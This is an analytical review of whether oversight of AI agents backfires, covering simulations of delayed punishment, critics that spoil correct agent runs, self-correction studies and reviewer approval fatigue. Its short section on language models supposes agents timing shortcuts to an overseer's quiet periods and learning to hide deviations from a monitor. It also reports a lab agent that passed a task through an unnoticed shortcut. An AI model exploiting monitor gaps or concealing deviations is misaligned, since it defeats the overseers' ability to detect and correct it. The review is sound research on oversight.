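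Itkin ran each condition with 50 random seeds, for 500 steps per run. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in what Itkin calls runaway.

| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" is a misleading word for this outcome. A run counts as runaway if the share of radical agents exceeds 40% at any point in its second half. The average share over that half never exceeded 30% in any of these runs, so the agents were swinging rather than permanently escaping control. The percentages also depend on Itkin's choice of threshold. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, the rate is 100% with a threshold of 30% and 64% with a threshold of 50%. The ranking of the agents stays the same throughout that range.

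The result is clearest for reactive agents. Without delay, all 50 runs were stable. With a delay of two steps, 90% were still stable, but with three steps, 62% were runaway. Only the delay differed between these conditions, so it caused the instability.

The zeros for fixed-policy agents follow from the design. These agents never respond to the alarm, so there is no feedback loop that a delay could destabilise. The overseer also can't influence them, so their radical behaviour stays at 8% however harshly it punishes them. They are a useful control condition, but they don't show what successful oversight looks like.

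The results for learning agents are harder to interpret because only about 42% of their runs were stable even with no delay. Most of the rest oscillated without crossing the 40% line. Delay made many of these oscillations larger, so it worsened existing instability, but this is weaker evidence that delay creates instability where there was none.

Itkin repeated the comparison on a more densely connected network. The ranking was the same, but 27% of the reactive runs were now runaway even without delay, apparently because the agents were more closely connected.

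### Memory as a damper

At every delay Itkin tested above zero, learning agents did better than reactive ones, even though an agent that learns could discover the overseer's quiet periods and exploit them. According to Itkin, reactive agents all turn radical as soon as the alarm looks low. The punishment arrives late, they retreat together, and the alarm falls again. A learning agent's estimates still include the losses from earlier punishments, so it is slower to take advantage of each quiet period.

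This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate memory. The learning agents also sometimes act at random, and each learns its own estimates, so they are less likely to move all at once. Itkin lists random exploration and variety across the network among the reasons the simulation is steadier than the equation. A cleaner test would give reactive agents a simple record of past penalties and change nothing else. Itkin also tried only one reactive rule.

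If memory is what helps, it seems to postpone the problem more than remove it. In a separate set of runs with a sharper response, the runaway rate for learning agents rose from 10% without delay to 72% at a delay of 30 steps, with no sign of levelling off. Changing how fast the agents learned and how much they valued future rewards made little difference. Across nine combinations of these settings, the rate was about 15% without delay and between 65% and 75% at a delay of 20 steps.

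### Gentler responses and a learning regulator

Itkin tested response sharpness with learning agents at a fixed delay of 15 steps.

| Sharpness k | Runaway | Oscillating | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 14% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 56% |
| 7 | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| 10 | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| 40 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

Sharper responses made runaway more common, which is consistent with the formula for the critical delay, and the biggest increase was between a sharpness of 7 and 10. At the gentlest setting, 70% of runs were stable despite the 15-step delay, compared with about 42% at a sharpness of 10 with no delay. For these agents, softening the response therefore did more for stability than removing the delay would have done at the higher sharpness, although the runaway rate was slightly higher (16% against 10%).

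Another option is to let the overseer learn too. Itkin replaced the fixed overseer with a Q-learning regulator that chose how much force to apply and received a higher reward when there were few radical agents and it used little force. With the same six-step delay as before, the runaway rate fell from 32% to 20%, but oscillation rose from 32% to 40%.

With 50 runs per condition, this is a difference between 16 runs and 10. The 95% confidence interval extends from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 29, so the regulator may have had no effect. A small flaw in the code also made the regulator's learning rule use the current alarm instead of the delayed one. Itkin presents the experiment as exploratory and suggests that a regulator working from stale information might at best turn severe swings into milder ones.

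The overseer in all these runs reacts late but measures behaviour correctly. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) gives the overseer a classifier that makes mistakes, in a similar population of 240 agents. Delay made the population unstable, while misclassification led the overseer to punish useful agents and spare dangerous ones. These mistakes mattered most for the few agents that connected different communities. Reducing either fault would not have fixed the other. The population's total output stayed almost the same whatever the error rate, so an overseer that tracked only the total would have missed the harm.

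### Models in which delay does no harm

A delayed response does not always destabilise a population. Itkin cites Ryota Iijima's *On delayed discrete evolutionary dynamics* (2012), which found a class of models where a mixed population stays stable however long the delay is.

Alboszta and Miękisz, in *Stability of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Discrete Replicator Dynamics with Time Delay*, show that whether a delay causes cycles can depend on how it enters the model. They studied one game, in which each strategy does better when it is rare, and modelled the delay in two ways. In their social model, players copy others according to how well each strategy did some time ago. The population returns to equilibrium if the delay is short and oscillates if it is long. In their biological model, players have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring join the game only after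 a delay. In this model, the population returns to equilibrium however long the delay is.

Their proof shows why. In the social model, old information sets the direction in which the population moves, so if the old share was too high, the share keeps falling even if it is already too low. In the biological model, old information determines the composition of the newcomers, which lies between the population's old composition and the resting point. The population moves part of the way towards the newcomers' composition, so it cannot overshoot the resting point.

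The same distinction came up in the debate model, where averaging one's present belief with old messages was safe but adjusting it by an old gap was not. This suggests wording corrections as target values rather than as changes. If the insurer's verifier writes "take off £1,000", an agent that has already fixed the error may subtract the amount again. If it writes "the sum should be £4,000", acting on the message twice does no harm. Itkin's delayed punishment resembles the social model, in that agents learn whether the penalty for deviating is currently high or low but have to work out for themselves how far to move.

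The effect of delay also depends on how widely it applies. *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* examines games in which the payoff from an action falls as more players choose it, as the payoff from deviating does under Itkin's overseer. A small probability of late information can stabilise such a game, but a large one can destabilise it. Perhaps a few late players help by keeping the others from all switching at once. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary games with two species and delayed reciprocity*, modelled two interacting populations. Delay between the populations only changed how long they took to settle, but delay within a population could produce oscillation.

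An overseer that punishes late may also end up with more deviation but no cycles. In a public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, and free riders keep their money and share the benefit. *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022) simulates such a game with delayed fines for free riders. The longer the delay, the less the fines deterred them. The delay caused oscillation in some versions of the game, but in others the cycles the researchers had expected did not appear.

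### People who respond to control by doing less

People also adapt to overseers, and not only by calculating the chance of punishment. The best-known experiment is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One participant, the principal, first chooses whether to set a minimum for how much another, the agent, must do for them. The agent then decides how much to do.

In one version, the agent has 120 units of money and can transfer any amount to the principal, who receives two units for each one transferred. The principal can leave the agent free or impose a minimum transfer of 10 units. A purely selfish agent would transfer nothing if left free and 10 if controlled, so controlling such an agent can only help the principal. Yet most agents transferred less when the principal imposed the minimum, and those who reacted badly often said they took it as a sign of distrust.

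Whether control benefits the principal depends on the mix of agents. Suppose that 40% of agents would give nothing voluntarily, and that the minimum therefore brings in an extra 4 units per agent, averaged over all agents. If the other 60% cut their transfers by more than about 7 units each, the principal loses overall.

Later experiments confirmed the reaction but cast doubt on its size. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and again observed hidden costs, but subtitled their note "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran three more repetitions with 364 participants. The hidden costs were small, but larger when participants' pay did not depend on their choices. *FORRT's The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a database of replications, classes a 2012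 version of this work as mixed. Most of the evidence suggests that people resent control, but usually not enough to make it counterproductive.

These experiments concern average performance, not stability. The principal decides once and the agent responds once, so no cycle can develop. A cycle would require the principal to see the reduced effort and tighten control further. Itkin cites a 2022 experiment by Salahshour and colleagues that comes closer to this. As punishment became less accurate, participants contributed less and punished one another more, and their gains fell by 45%. The cause was error, not delay. It is also unclear whether AI agents have any counterpart to this resentment.

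### From simulated agents to language models

Itkin's simulation contains no language models, and Itkin describes the equation as a caricature, not a forecast. Whether the result applies to a particular team of agents depends on what the team can see and what it gains from deviating.

Agents can react to the overseer only if they have some way to tell how strict it currently is, and many language-model agents do not. If the insurer's payments agents never learn how strict the gate is, and nobody retrains them on the results, they are closer to fixed-policy agents, and their behaviour will not change as the gate tightens or loosens. But an agent that has just had three requests refused has some evidence of the gate's strictness, and it may well change its next request.

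The agents must also gain something by deviating. Itkin's agents receive a numerical reward at every step. A deployed language model usually receives no such reward while it works, though its training may have made it tend to take shortcuts that finish a task. If developers keep training it on the results of its work, it does receive a reward, but the cycle would then run over weeks of retraining instead of minutes.

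Agent designs vary greatly in memory. An agent that starts every task with an empty record is reactive in Itkin's sense, however sophisticated its reasoning. An agent that keeps a log of past refusals has what a learning agent has, and perhaps more, since it could work out that the gate is running late and plan around the delay. It might then wait for a correction it knows is coming, or time its shortcuts for the quiet periods. We cannot tell which from Q-learning with 36 situations, and Itkin acknowledges that the simulated agents neither reason strategically nor communicate.

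Training a model against a monitor can also teach the model to hide what the monitor detects, so that the monitor raises fewer alarms while the deviation continues.

In one respect, language models may be more fragile than the simulated agents. Itkin's learning agents each had their own history and made their own random choices, which kept them from moving in step. When a company runs hundreds of copies of one model with the same instructions, the copies differ much less. If they all read the same signal, they may all respond in the same way at the same time, as the reactive agents did.

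## The case that interventions disrupt work that would have succeeded

In Itkin's models, oversight does harm because corrections arrive late or because agents exploit the overseer's quiet periods. A simpler argument is that an agent partway through a task may already have a good plan or the right answer, and an interruption can make the agent abandon it. This can happen even when the intervention is prompt and agents don't adapt to the overseer.

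In one example from their experiments, Vasudev and colleagues gave an agent a trivia question about the year a certain variety show began. Without interruptions, the agent immediately gave the right answer, 1974. When a critic interrupted it three times, it searched at length and answered 2004.

### Three agents and a critic

The experiments used three language models as agents (Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1) on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several articles, GAIA has tasks for a general assistant with web access and tools, and ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated home. An agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

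The critic was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. During a task, it estimated the probability of failure after each action and intervened if this exceeded 60%, either by undoing the action (a rollback) or by adding a warning. The researchers tested four variants, using each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, adjusted to match observed failure rates more closely.

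On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen step from a failing run than to a randomly chosen step from a successful run. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC does not measure what happens after the critic intervenes.

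| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic (worst to best variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
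| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax's performance by about 26 percentage points, while GLM's did not drop. On GAIA, every variant made every agent perform worse. The uncalibrated warning produced the one clear gain, raising Qwen's success by 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where agents mostly fail.

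The evidence for this gain is much weaker than the evidence for the harm, since MiniMax's losses are far too large to be chance. The gain has a p-value of 0.014, but it is the best of four variants, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as an indication of direction only.

### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

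p·r − (1 − p)·d

so intervention raises it only if

p > d/(r + d)

Suppose an overseer rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 15% of successful ones. The table shows the effect on 100 runs of an easy task and 100 runs of a hard one.

| | Task that succeeds 80% of the time | Task that succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 20 | 80 |
| Rescued | 6 | 24 |
| Spoiled | 12 | 3 |
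| Successes with the overseer | 74 | 41 |

The same overseer reduces the number of successful runs by 6 on the easy task and increases it by 21 on the hard one. It has no net effect when a third of runs would fail without it.

In one pass through 100 HotPotQA tasks with Qwen, the agent solved 58 on its own. Intervention made 11 of those fail and rescued 7 of the other 42, so it disrupted 19% of successes (d) and recovered 17% of failures (r). At those rates, intervention would raise the success rate only if the agent alone failed more than 53% of tasks, but it failed only 42%.

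The condition becomes much harder to meet as agents improve. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same accounting to point out that the rescue rate must be more than 3 times the spoiling rate when an agent's success rate is 75%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%. Suppose the insurer's payments agent is right 95% of the time and a verifier spoils 6% of its correct proposals. In every 100 proposals, the verifier then spoils nearly 6 and can fix at most 5.

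This calculation weights every run equally, which is often wrong. In the easy task above, the overseer would still be worth having if rescuing a run did more than twice as much good as spoiling one did harm. That condition is easily met if failure means an irreversible payment to the wrong person and a spoiled run means a day's wait.

The condition is also arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs its numbers come from. Vasudev and colleagues count its agreement with their results as support, but testing it requires a forecast from separate data. Some of their counts also conflict with their success rates. For GLM on HotPotQA and GAIA together, they list 58 rescued runs and 13 spoiled ones, which would be a clear gain, yet GLM's success rate stayed level or fell. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence than the rescue and spoiling rates reported for each agent.

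### How one interruption leads to the next

According to Vasudev and colleagues, in every spoiled run the agent alone would have succeeded within its first two steps, which is an argument for forbidding the earliest interventions. An early rollback could make an agent drop a correct answer and start searching. The critic then flagged the search as risky and intervened again. One agent, asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, had the answer immediately but repeated this loop until it ran out of steps, and never answered.

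With MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. This is the study's closest result to instability, because each intervention makes another more likely. The limits on steps and interventions stop this positive feedback from going further. The fall in success rates is a loss of average performance, and it would look the same if each interruption did its damage independently.

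### What a 50-task pilot can detect

Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing a critic before deploying it. The developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention, estimates p, r and d, and deploys the critic only if p is comfortably above d/(r + d).

In a pilot on ALFWorld with 50 tasks and three runs of each, Qwen failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time, so the pilot results implied a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, all four variants did raise Qwen's success rate.

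These percentages come from 150 runs, of which only 16 succeeded without intervention. Intervention spoiled 9 of those 16 and rescued 16 of the other 134. Because the spoiling rate is based on so few runs, its 95% confidence interval extends from about 33% to 77%. It is also uncertain whether intervention raises or lowers the success rate overall. Of the 25 runs whose outcome changed, 16 improved, and if changes were equally likely to help or hurt, at least 16 of 25 would be improvements about 11% of the time.

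A pilot of this size is much better at detecting large drops in the success rate than small ones. A drop of 26 points would mean about 13 more failures in 50 tasks, which would be hard to miss, whereas a drop of 3 points would mean only one or two. The forecast also holds only for similar work. Reitich found that rates pooled over easy and hard problems can mispredict the result when the mix changes, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying estimates from one kind of task to another. Because a pilot compares final outcomes, it would not reveal oscillation that leaves the success rate unchanged.

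### Self-optimising agents at Massachusetts General Hospital

When interruptions cause more failures than they prevent, Vasudev and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish several runs and choosing the best. A perfect judge choosing between two runs would have raised MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA from 64% to 75%, but a language model that compared only the final answers did about as well as chance.

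In a hospital study, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) compared steering with selection directly. They studied a team of agents that rewrites its own instructions for finding a symptom in clinical notes. One agent reads each note and decides whether the symptom is present. Other agents explain its errors and revise its instructions. These agents work on whichever problem has not yet met its target, missed cases or false alarms, and start with missed cases if neither has.

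The researchers used 400 notes, half for development and half for validation, and ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of notes, chest pain in 12%, and "brain fog" after Covid in 3%. For brain fog, the share of true cases the system found in the validation notes swung between 0% and 100%. It found none in rounds 3 and 6, although its accuracy was at least 95% because nearly all notes were negative. Instructions that reduced false alarms made the system miss cases, and attempts to recover those cases destabilised it again.

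This is oscillation in the strict sense, and overly strong corrections caused it without any stale information. The evidence is thin, though, because the swing from all to none involved only the six or so notes with brain fog in the validation half.

Cagan and colleagues then tried two overseers. A guiding agent told the system to try another direction whenever a round brought no improvement. A selector let all seven rounds finish and chose the version with the best score on the development notes. The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged notes that are true cases, and a perfect score is 1.

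| Symptom | Round 1, no overseer | Round 7, no overseer | Guiding agent | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The selector did better than the guide on two of the three symptoms and equally well on the third, so redirection was worse than selection. But the guide still did better than the unsupervised seventh round on two of the three symptoms.

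The guide failed on brain fog because it had fitted the instructions to peculiarities of the development notes, not because it was unstable. It reached 0.47 on those notes and zero on the validation notes. MGH CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary on the group's website, states that the guide intensified the oscillations, but the group's paper reports less oscillation on the development notes.

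The selector also chose round 1 every time, so stopping after one round would have given identical results. The study is therefore better evidence against prolonged self-optimisation than for selection.

### Models that revise their own answers

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and may change it, so the overseer and the agent are the same model. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that one round of self-correction lowered GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems from 191 to 183. Because only 9 answers were wrong at first, Reitich calculates that the model changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

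Newer models do better at self-correction. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often when the answers were harder to check. This happened on at most 2.1% of items in logic puzzles with easily verified solutions, but on up to 13.25% in two harder reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

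The highest figure came from Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice reasoning questions. It changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point even though 26% of its answers had switched. These experiments had only one round of revision, so they cannot show whether answers would keep switching back and forth.

Stronger models have less to gain from intervention. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point as Reitich about high success rates. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three older models repaired the smallest share of its own errors, 16.7%, compared with 26.8% and 29.1% for the other two.

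In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) measured oscillation over several rounds, counting a task as oscillating if the answer changed and then changed back. When they simply asked GPT-4 to reconsider, this happened on 14.5% of 440 reasoning tasks, yet average accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.2%. Revision can therefore be unstable for some tasks while it improves the average. Their method diagnoses the type of error, restores the earlier answer if a revision looks worse, and stops when answers start to alternate. It reduced oscillation to 3.6% and raised accuracy to 79.8%. The experiment allowed at most three revisions, so it cannot show whether the alternation would have continued.

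A method in *BiVerify* (2026) checks mathematical solutions both forwards and backwards. It repaired 261 wrong answers and spoiled 22 right ones, raising accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. These figures imply that it repaired about 40% of wrong answers and spoiled about 4% of right ones. At those rates, it would raise the accuracy of any model that gets more than about 9% of answers wrong. Of the 288 answers it corrected at least once, 27 ended up wrong again and another 13 went wrong before returning to the right answer.

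Part of the apparent harm in such studies may be unrelated to reasoning. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated changes in a model's answer from changes in whether the scoring program could read it. Where unreadable answers were common, they usually accounted for more of the change in accuracy than genuine changes of answer did, and a different prompt could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain. Genuine changes of answer were rare in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, but common and often harmful in models with 2 billion or fewer.

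Some of the disruption Vasudev and colleagues found is also of this kind. One interrupted agent reasoned correctly but submitted a line of code instead of "yes", and many MiniMax runs submitted no answer, which is still a failure for the user.

### Were the interventions badly designed?

Defenders of oversight can reply that the critic and its interventions were crude. Neither the rollback nor the warning told the agent what was wrong, and the critic interrupted far too often. In the pass through HotPotQA described above, 78 of 100 tasks had at least three interventions, although Qwen alone would have failed only 42. So the critic must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen would have solved. An AUROC of 0.94 does not rule this out, because a critic can rank runs well and still intervene at the wrong threshold.

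Vasudev and colleagues tested several improvements, with little success. Raising or lowering the alarm level never restored Qwen's unaided success rate of 57%, and a critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better. A warning tailored to the task raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

They also calculated that if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would exceed the unaided rate by 4 to 8 points. For MiniMax, a loss of 26 points would become a gain of 4. The reply is therefore right that false alarms caused the harm, but better prediction alone would not make these interventions very useful.

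It may be better to predict whether intervening will help than whether the task will fail. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point to compare continuing, handing the task to a stronger agent, and quitting. Among states with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, so the risk score could not separate tasks worth handing over from those better abandoned.

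They then trained one controller on the results of intervening and compared it with one that intervened when it predicted failure. On 300 new tasks, the first handed 35% of tasks to GPT-5.4, the stronger model, and succeeded on 45%, while the second handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Some of the first controller's advantage may come from better decisions about when to quit. On HotPotQA, where Vasudev and colleagues found the harm, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero, but the intervention there was only a second look by the same model.

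More specific feedback can help as well. The method in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checks individual claims while a model is working on a mathematics problem and reports any violations. Accuracy improved among the answers it flagged, so interrupting a model mid-task is not harmful in itself. Other designs aim to interrupt less. *Learn then Bet* (2026) shows how to bound the probability of a false intervention, and *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that acts only on evidence of a problem and picks the least disruptive response. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an intervention works best when it targets the kind of error that caused the failure.

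However, whether an intervention is well designed depends on the agent receiving it. Reitich gave one model a worked solution written by another and asked it to solve the same problem. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions under the same procedure, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed only 10 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

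## The case that oversight wears down the overseer

An approval gate interrupts the person who reviews requests as well as the agent that makes them. If reviewing many requests makes that person worse at judging them, adding checks can leave an organisation less protected.

### How more checks can catch fewer errors

Suppose the insurer employs one reviewer, who has an hour a day for approvals. The payments agents make ten wrong proposals a day, and the gate sends the riskiest-looking proposals to the reviewer. The figures in the table are invented, and are based on the assumptions that a reviewer catches a smaller share of errors when hurried and that most errors are in the riskiest proposals.

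| Requests per day | Minutes for each | Wrong proposals among them | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 80% | 5.6 |
| 60 | 1 | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 180 | 0.33 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |

After a costly mistake, the insurer raises the number of requests from 20 to 60. The reviewer now sees two more wrong proposals but stops fewer overall. If the insurer concludes from the extra losses that the gate is too lax, it will add still more requests.

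This is positive feedback, because the response to errors produces more errors. It needs no delay and causes no oscillation. The reviewer gradually comes to approve almost everything, and the system can stay in that state indefinitely. It loses protection but does not become unstable in the strict sense.

Mitchell and colleagues explain why attention might fall this way. Someone who approves an agent's actions has to judge each step as an expert would, follow a plan that keeps changing and remember what the agent has already done, usually while trying to finish their own work. People make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and they do not easily switch to slower reasoning mid-task. A dangerous request that follows forty harmless ones may therefore get the same quick approval, a problem known as approval fatigue.

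### Approval rates and a planted danger

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, for a long time asked for permission before most actions by default. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%.

These rates are weak evidence of inattention, because an alert reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send requests to a second AI agent instead of a person. The second agent approves about 99% of what it reviews, even though it does not get tired. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which is stronger evidence about attention. They can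 evidently be critical when a decision seems worth making, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

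The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Even early in a session, about 83% approved the command. Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of that failure, although the testers may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work.

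Overseers' habits also change over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

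This is the best evidence for an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work is under way. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so a rising interruption rate need not mean that they are catching more dangerous actions.

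*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that as people gained experience reviewing code written by AI agents, they approved more of it and put less effort into their comments. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so a general drift towards leniency cannot explain the change. The reviewers might instead have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good, and the paper calls its evidence for habituation only suggestive.

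### Fewer requests without more care

If fatigue is the problem, asking people less often should make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

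One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. People in the third group first wrote a standing rule (allow, ask me, or never) for each of four kinds of action, and these rules determined which actions reached them.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unauthorised actions approved when shown | All unauthorised actions that went ahead |
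|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| AI model filters | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The people with the fewest requests were not the most careful. Those who wrote their own rules set 81% of them to "ask me", then usually said yes when asked. The last column counts everything their rules blocked or allowed automatically, so their poor result is not due only to which actions reached them. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

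Yan's experiment cannot show what happens over a working day, because the task took only about 11 minutes. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. The experiment does show that halving the number of requests is not enough to make people scrutinise them more closely. Schedules that limit how often people are asked depend on that extra scrutiny for part of their benefit.

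### Do organisations respond with more checks?

In the last step of the loop, the organisation adds checks when errors get through, but users of coding agents have been found to remove checks when they get too many requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the request did not show the user what would happen. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

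Anthropic responded by asking people for approval less often and making an automated reviewer the default. There is good evidence that people approve dangerous requests, and fairly good evidence that they do so more as requests accumulate, but none of these studies follows an organisation through a full round of the loop. Individual programmers can switch off an approval gate when it annoys them, but the insurer's reviewer probably can't. An organisation that answers to auditors may well add checks after an incident, though this is an inference.

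Software can also make the effects of fatigue permanent. A tool that learns from approvals given in a hurry will stop asking for approval even when the user has time to review the request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on such requests. People adjusted their scrutiny to how important the task was, how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

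### Fieldwork in a fruit-fly laboratory

Even a fully alert reviewer might not do much better. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents performed ordinary research tasks. One agent had to measure how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the fault only when they reconstructed what the agent had done.

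In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher explained that one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame and still produce a plausible-looking graph.

An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. Passi and Singh call the space in which these faults arise the goal-plan-execution gap. They argue that effective oversight requires the overseer to know what the system can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval requests and pause buttons, but neglect the knowledge and observation that overseers need to tell when to use them.

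More information is not an easy fix, because the overseer has to read it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log came to 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. The overseer may end up responsible for failures they had no practical way to prevent, a position Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone".

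This fieldwork did not measure fatigue or loss of skill. It suggests that some of the failures blamed on them happen because the information reviewers are shown gives them no reason to reject bad work. Breaks and shorter shifts would not help with that, but a plot chosen to expose the likely errors might.

### Loss of skill

Rest can restore a reviewer's attention, but not skills lost through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. In this slower loop, the reviewer practises less as an agent takes over the work, and so spots fewer errors. The agent then appears more reliable than it is, which gives the organisation a reason to hand over more work.

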